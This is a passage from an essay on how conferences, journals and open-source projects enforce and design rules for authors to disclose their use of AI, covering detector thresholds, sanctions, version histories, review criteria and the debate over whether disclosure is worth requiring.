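Conferences have mostly punished careless use. ICLR announced that it would reject any 2026 submission with extensive undisclosed use. It used detectors only to select papers for a closer look, and took action only if a senior member of the review team found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference. ICLR (2026) later explained that its enforcement against authors relied largely on references to nonexistent publications. At least three people checked each paper with a flagged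 reference, because the software that flagged references made many mistakes. It sometimes flagged a real paper whose title the authors had translated into English.

ICLR rejected 779 submissions without review for all kinds of violations and did not report how many involved undisclosed language-model use. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that about 6,900 submissions had no AI statement. Even if all 779 had been rejected for lacking a statement, nearly nine in ten of the submissions without one would have escaped this penalty. Some of those submissions may not have involved a model, though.

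Checks for invented references catch very few of the papers written with help from models. An audit described in infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026) found such references in one of every 277 papers published in the first seven weeks of 2026. If researchers used models for two-thirds of those papers, the check would catch at most one in 185 of the assisted papers.

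The preprint server arXiv also punishes authors who submit unchecked model output. According to CERN Courier (2026), they risk a year's suspension if a submission contains clear evidence of this, such as a model's instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Some must then publish about three peer-reviewed papers before they can post freely again. An author who leaves such an instruction in can be suspended even after declaring AI use, while one who hides AI use but checks the output carefully is unlikely to be. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

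The organisers of the NeurIPS position paper track went further and counted a missing disclosure against authors. They allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and required authors to state how they had used it. The organisers divided each paper into passages of about 100 words and calculated the share that Pangram flagged. They rejected a paper if the share was at least 90%, or at least 80% when there was other evidence, such as another rejected paper by one of the authors. If the authors had declared no AI use, or had declared nothing, the organisers rejected the paper at 50% or more. This lower threshold led to 22 of the 178 rejections.

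Judging by the same numbers, most authors probably did declare something. Pangram flagged at least half the passages in roughly 600 papers. The organisers rejected 178 of these and requested evidence for another 123, which leaves about 300 papers with scores between 50% and 80%. If the organisers applied their limits consistently, all of these authors had declared some AI use, compared with at most 22 in that range who had not. The declarations may still be inaccurate. An author who declares copy-editing when Pangram flags 70% of the paper may have had much more help, just as the SymPy developer suspected that contributors were declaring too little.

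A lower limit for authors who declare nothing gives them a reason to declare some use, but not necessarily all of it. It also relies on the detector being right about those who truthfully declare no use. The organisers reduced the risk of false positives by first testing Pangram on 159 conference papers from 2022, none of which reached 50%.

Sanctions for related offences can be much harsher. ICML, for example, rejected 497 papers because reviewers had broken a promise not to use AI. But sanctions do little to deter authors who don't expect to be caught.

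### Making honesty cheaper

A journal can make declaring AI use less risky by hiding the declaration from referees, as OBHDP does during review. In the earlier example, the author faced a 23% risk that at least one of five people would hold a declaration against the paper. If three of the five are referees who never see the declaration, the risk falls to about 10%.

Hiding declarations from referees withholds information they may need. Referees who aren't told that a model wrote the analysis code won't know to check it more closely. A journal could avoid this by hiding only declarations of editing and translation, and still requiring authors to describe any use of AI in the research in the methods section. No one seems to have tested whether hiding declarations makes authors more honest.

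A promise not to penalise authors for declaring AI use is simpler but harder to keep. Staiman, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, wants publishers to state clearly whether AI use will affect the review of a paper. An editor can promise not to reject a paper because of a declaration, but can't guarantee that a referee will ignore it. rOpenSci's *Software Review in the Era of AI*, a set of preliminary policies from an organisation whose volunteers review research software, warns that reviewers may consider AI use when they choose which packages to review. Authors who used it extensively may therefore wait longer for a reviewer. The warning is fair to authors, but it also gives them a reason to understate their use.

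A third approach is to ask authors about named tasks, as ICLR will for 2027. An author can then hide a listed use only by giving a false answer. Mirończuk describes a related proposal by Resnik and Hosseini to limit mandatory disclosure to intentional and substantial use, such as producing evidence or analysis. Authors could choose whether to disclose editing, and wouldn't need to disclose a suggested phrase. Fewer authors would have to declare anything, but each author would have to judge what is substantial.

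Naming the task can also make a truthful answer more damaging to the author. Mirończuk cites a 2023 experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 Americans judged researchers who delegated part of their work. Participants trusted a researcher less, and expected less accurate results, if the work went to a language model instead of a PhD student. They knew which task was delegated but not whether anyone had checked the output. A form that also asks how the author checked the output might therefore reduce this loss of trust, although the participants were members of the public, not referees.

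### Records made by the tools

Some tools create a record of AI use as people work. In January 2026, Eric Vergo told the Lean community about a pull request in which Claude Code had done most of the proving. Vergo had used claude-code-log to turn the session into a web page showing every prompt and every action the agent took. A reviewer with this log can see which ideas came from Vergo and which from the agent, in far more detail than in a tier or a one-sentence statement.

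But Vergo chose to attach the log. Someone who wants to hide AI use can leave out the log, attach only one of several sessions, or ask a chatbot in another window.

The labels that coding agents add to commits are just as easy to leave out. Contributors can delete them before submitting the change, switch them off, or copy the agent's code into a commit of their own. Even if a project required contributors to keep the labels, a missing label would not prove that the contributor worked without an agent.

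Journals can ask for version histories instead. At NeurIPS, each of the 123 papers under suspicion needed an online history that included the draft from before the authors used AI. The authors also had to identify the version just after the largest AI edits, show that those edits added no new substance, and show that people had checked the result. The organisers expect such records to become the default in future years.

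A version history is better evidence than a statement made after the fact, because inventing months of plausible drafts is hard. It is not proof, because an author can ask a chatbot for the argument and type it in by hand, and the first draft will look human. Requiring a history after submission also penalises honest authors who wrote offline or didn't save old versions.

### Judging the work and the person

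Another approach is to ask for something that a model can't easily supply. The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS), which publishes short papers about research software, used to require roughly three months of a developer's time as evidence of scholarly effort. Smith explains in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* that AI tools can now sometimes produce the same amount of code in three days or even three hours. The amount of code therefore no longer shows how much work a person did.

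The journal's 2026 criteria put more weight on other evidence:

- Authors must show that the software has affected research or is likely to, for example through publications that use it or comparisons with other tools.
- They must explain the main design choices, the alternatives they considered and why existing software was not enough.
- The project needs tests, documentation and a clear way for others to contribute.
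- Editors examine the development history. A project that began in private must first have at least six months of public history, with releases and public discussion of problems or changes.

Most of this evidence is useful whether or not the authors are honest about their AI use. Independent researchers who use the software and report problems are difficult to fake, and their reports give some evidence of its quality. The six-month rule is easier to satisfy without human work, because an author could have an agent write the whole package on the first day and release small changes over the next six months. An agent could also write the explanation of the design. The rule also delays honest authors, since someone who spent two years developing good software in private has to wait.

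rOpenSci decided not to adopt similar limits, because its authors often want feedback on software at an early stage. Its reviewers discuss the design with the authors at length, which it expects to cover much of what JOSS now looks for. That makes the review itself the main check, but it also takes more of the volunteers' time.

All of these organisations still use declarations. JOSS requires every paper to state whether the authors used generative AI. If they did, they must name the tools and versions, say where and how they used them, and confirm that people checked the output and made the main design decisions. The journal treats an incomplete or inaccurate disclosure as an ethical violation, with penalties from desk rejection to notifying the author's institution. At rOpenSci, authors who used no AI submit as before, so an empty section could mean either no use or undisclosed use. Those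 who used it describe how and confirm that they carefully reviewed the generated material.

pyOpenSci, a similar organisation for software in the programming language Python, wants the disclosure in the code as well. Wasser, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating LLMs in Open Source*, ask authors to declare AI use in the package's introductory file and at the top of each relevant module, the files that make up a package. A reviewer then knows which files to examine, which Cantera's single tier for a whole pull request does not show. The notes can become outdated, however, if people later rewrite the code or an agent adds more.

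Wasser and colleagues also require authors to review, edit and test AI-assisted code before volunteers see it, and to submit only code that they understand and can maintain. Reviewers can test that understanding by asking someone who designed a solver, for example, why it uses one algorithm instead of another and what would happen if the time step were too large. A contributor who can't answer isn't ready to maintain the code, whatever tier they reported.

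It is difficult to make sure that contributors answer reviewers' questions themselves. SciPy forbids contributors from using AI to write their explanations, and JOSS restricts its use in conversations with editors and reviewers, except for translation. But a contributor can paste a reviewer's question into a chatbot and return a convincing answer within minutes, so a ban on doing this relies on self-report as much as the original declaration did.

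Live questioning is harder to evade. Mirończuk suggests asking people, without a model to help them, about their evidence, assumptions and choice of methods, and warns against treating a single conversation as conclusive. Nobody has tested how well this works or how fair it is. It could disadvantage people who are nervous or speak English as a second language. It would also take a lot of time. A project with 100 pull requests a month would spend 33 hours on 20-minute calls, so it could question only a few contributors, perhaps those with the largest changes. A contributor could also pass by carefully studying code that a model wrote, so passing shows understanding but not whether the declared tier was accurate.

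### Whether disclosure is still worth requiring

If projects can test the work and question the person, they may not need a statement about AI. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that mathematics and theoretical computer science need stricter disclosure rules. Kretschmer reviewed for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to Kretschmer were low in quality and relied heavily on AI. Half of these were easy to spot, but experts rated one of the others positively after reading its polished opening pages and did not notice that the later proofs had no substance.

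SODA had a disclosure rule, but Kretschmer considers it too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and few well-intentioned authors gave enough detail to help a reviewer. Kretschmer concludes that venues should require detailed disclosures and researchers should treat writing them as part of the research.

The best reply is one of Kretschmer's own examples, a SODA submission whose authors admitted that a language model had written all of it and that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether it could get past human referees. A detailed declaration would have warned the referees, but people running such an experiment have every reason not to provide one. Even a truthful declaration would not have given them any understanding of their proofs, so they would still have failed Mirończuk's requirement that responsible authors be able to understand, justify and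 defend their claims. Mirończuk argues that a record of AI use can't establish this ability.

In *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, Leung (2026), writing for the medical publisher JMIR Publications, defends disclosure for a more practical reason. Leung argues that reviewers have limited time and can use it better if they know what a model did, where authors used it and who checked the results. This is the strongest answer to Mirończuk. Referees can't question every author about every claim, and a precise declaration helps them decide where to begin. If a model wrote the code for a clinical trial's analysis, researchers who want to repeat the work also need to know that, even if the author understands the code perfectly.

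Mirończuk accepts that authors should document AI use that affects the methods, but doubts that naming a task reveals enough. Two authors might both declare that they used a model to search the literature. One reads every paper it found and runs a separate search for other papers, while the other lets the model decide which evidence to include. Only the second author has delegated a scientific judgement to the model, but the identical declarations don't show this. A referee following Leung's advice would need to ask how each author chose the sources.

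Mirończuk suggests that journals concerned with authors' responsibility could instead ask them to confirm that they followed good research practice. This would draw attention to how authors evaluated a model's output, but Mirończuk admits that someone willing to misreport AI use could also lie about following good practice. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) similarly describes existing disclosure rules as largely unverifiable and more symbolic than effective. A confirmation of good practice is harder to check than a declaration of AI use, since a log can at least show that an author used a model.

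The two sides want declarations for different purposes. Leung's case for disclosure holds if enough authors are honest, because each accurate declaration saves a reviewer some time even when other authors stay silent. It fails if reviewers treat silence as evidence that no model was used, because they would then examine the honest authors' work more closely than everyone else's. Journals that keep disclosure for Leung's reason would therefore still need to check some papers with no declared AI use, chosen without relying on what the authors said.
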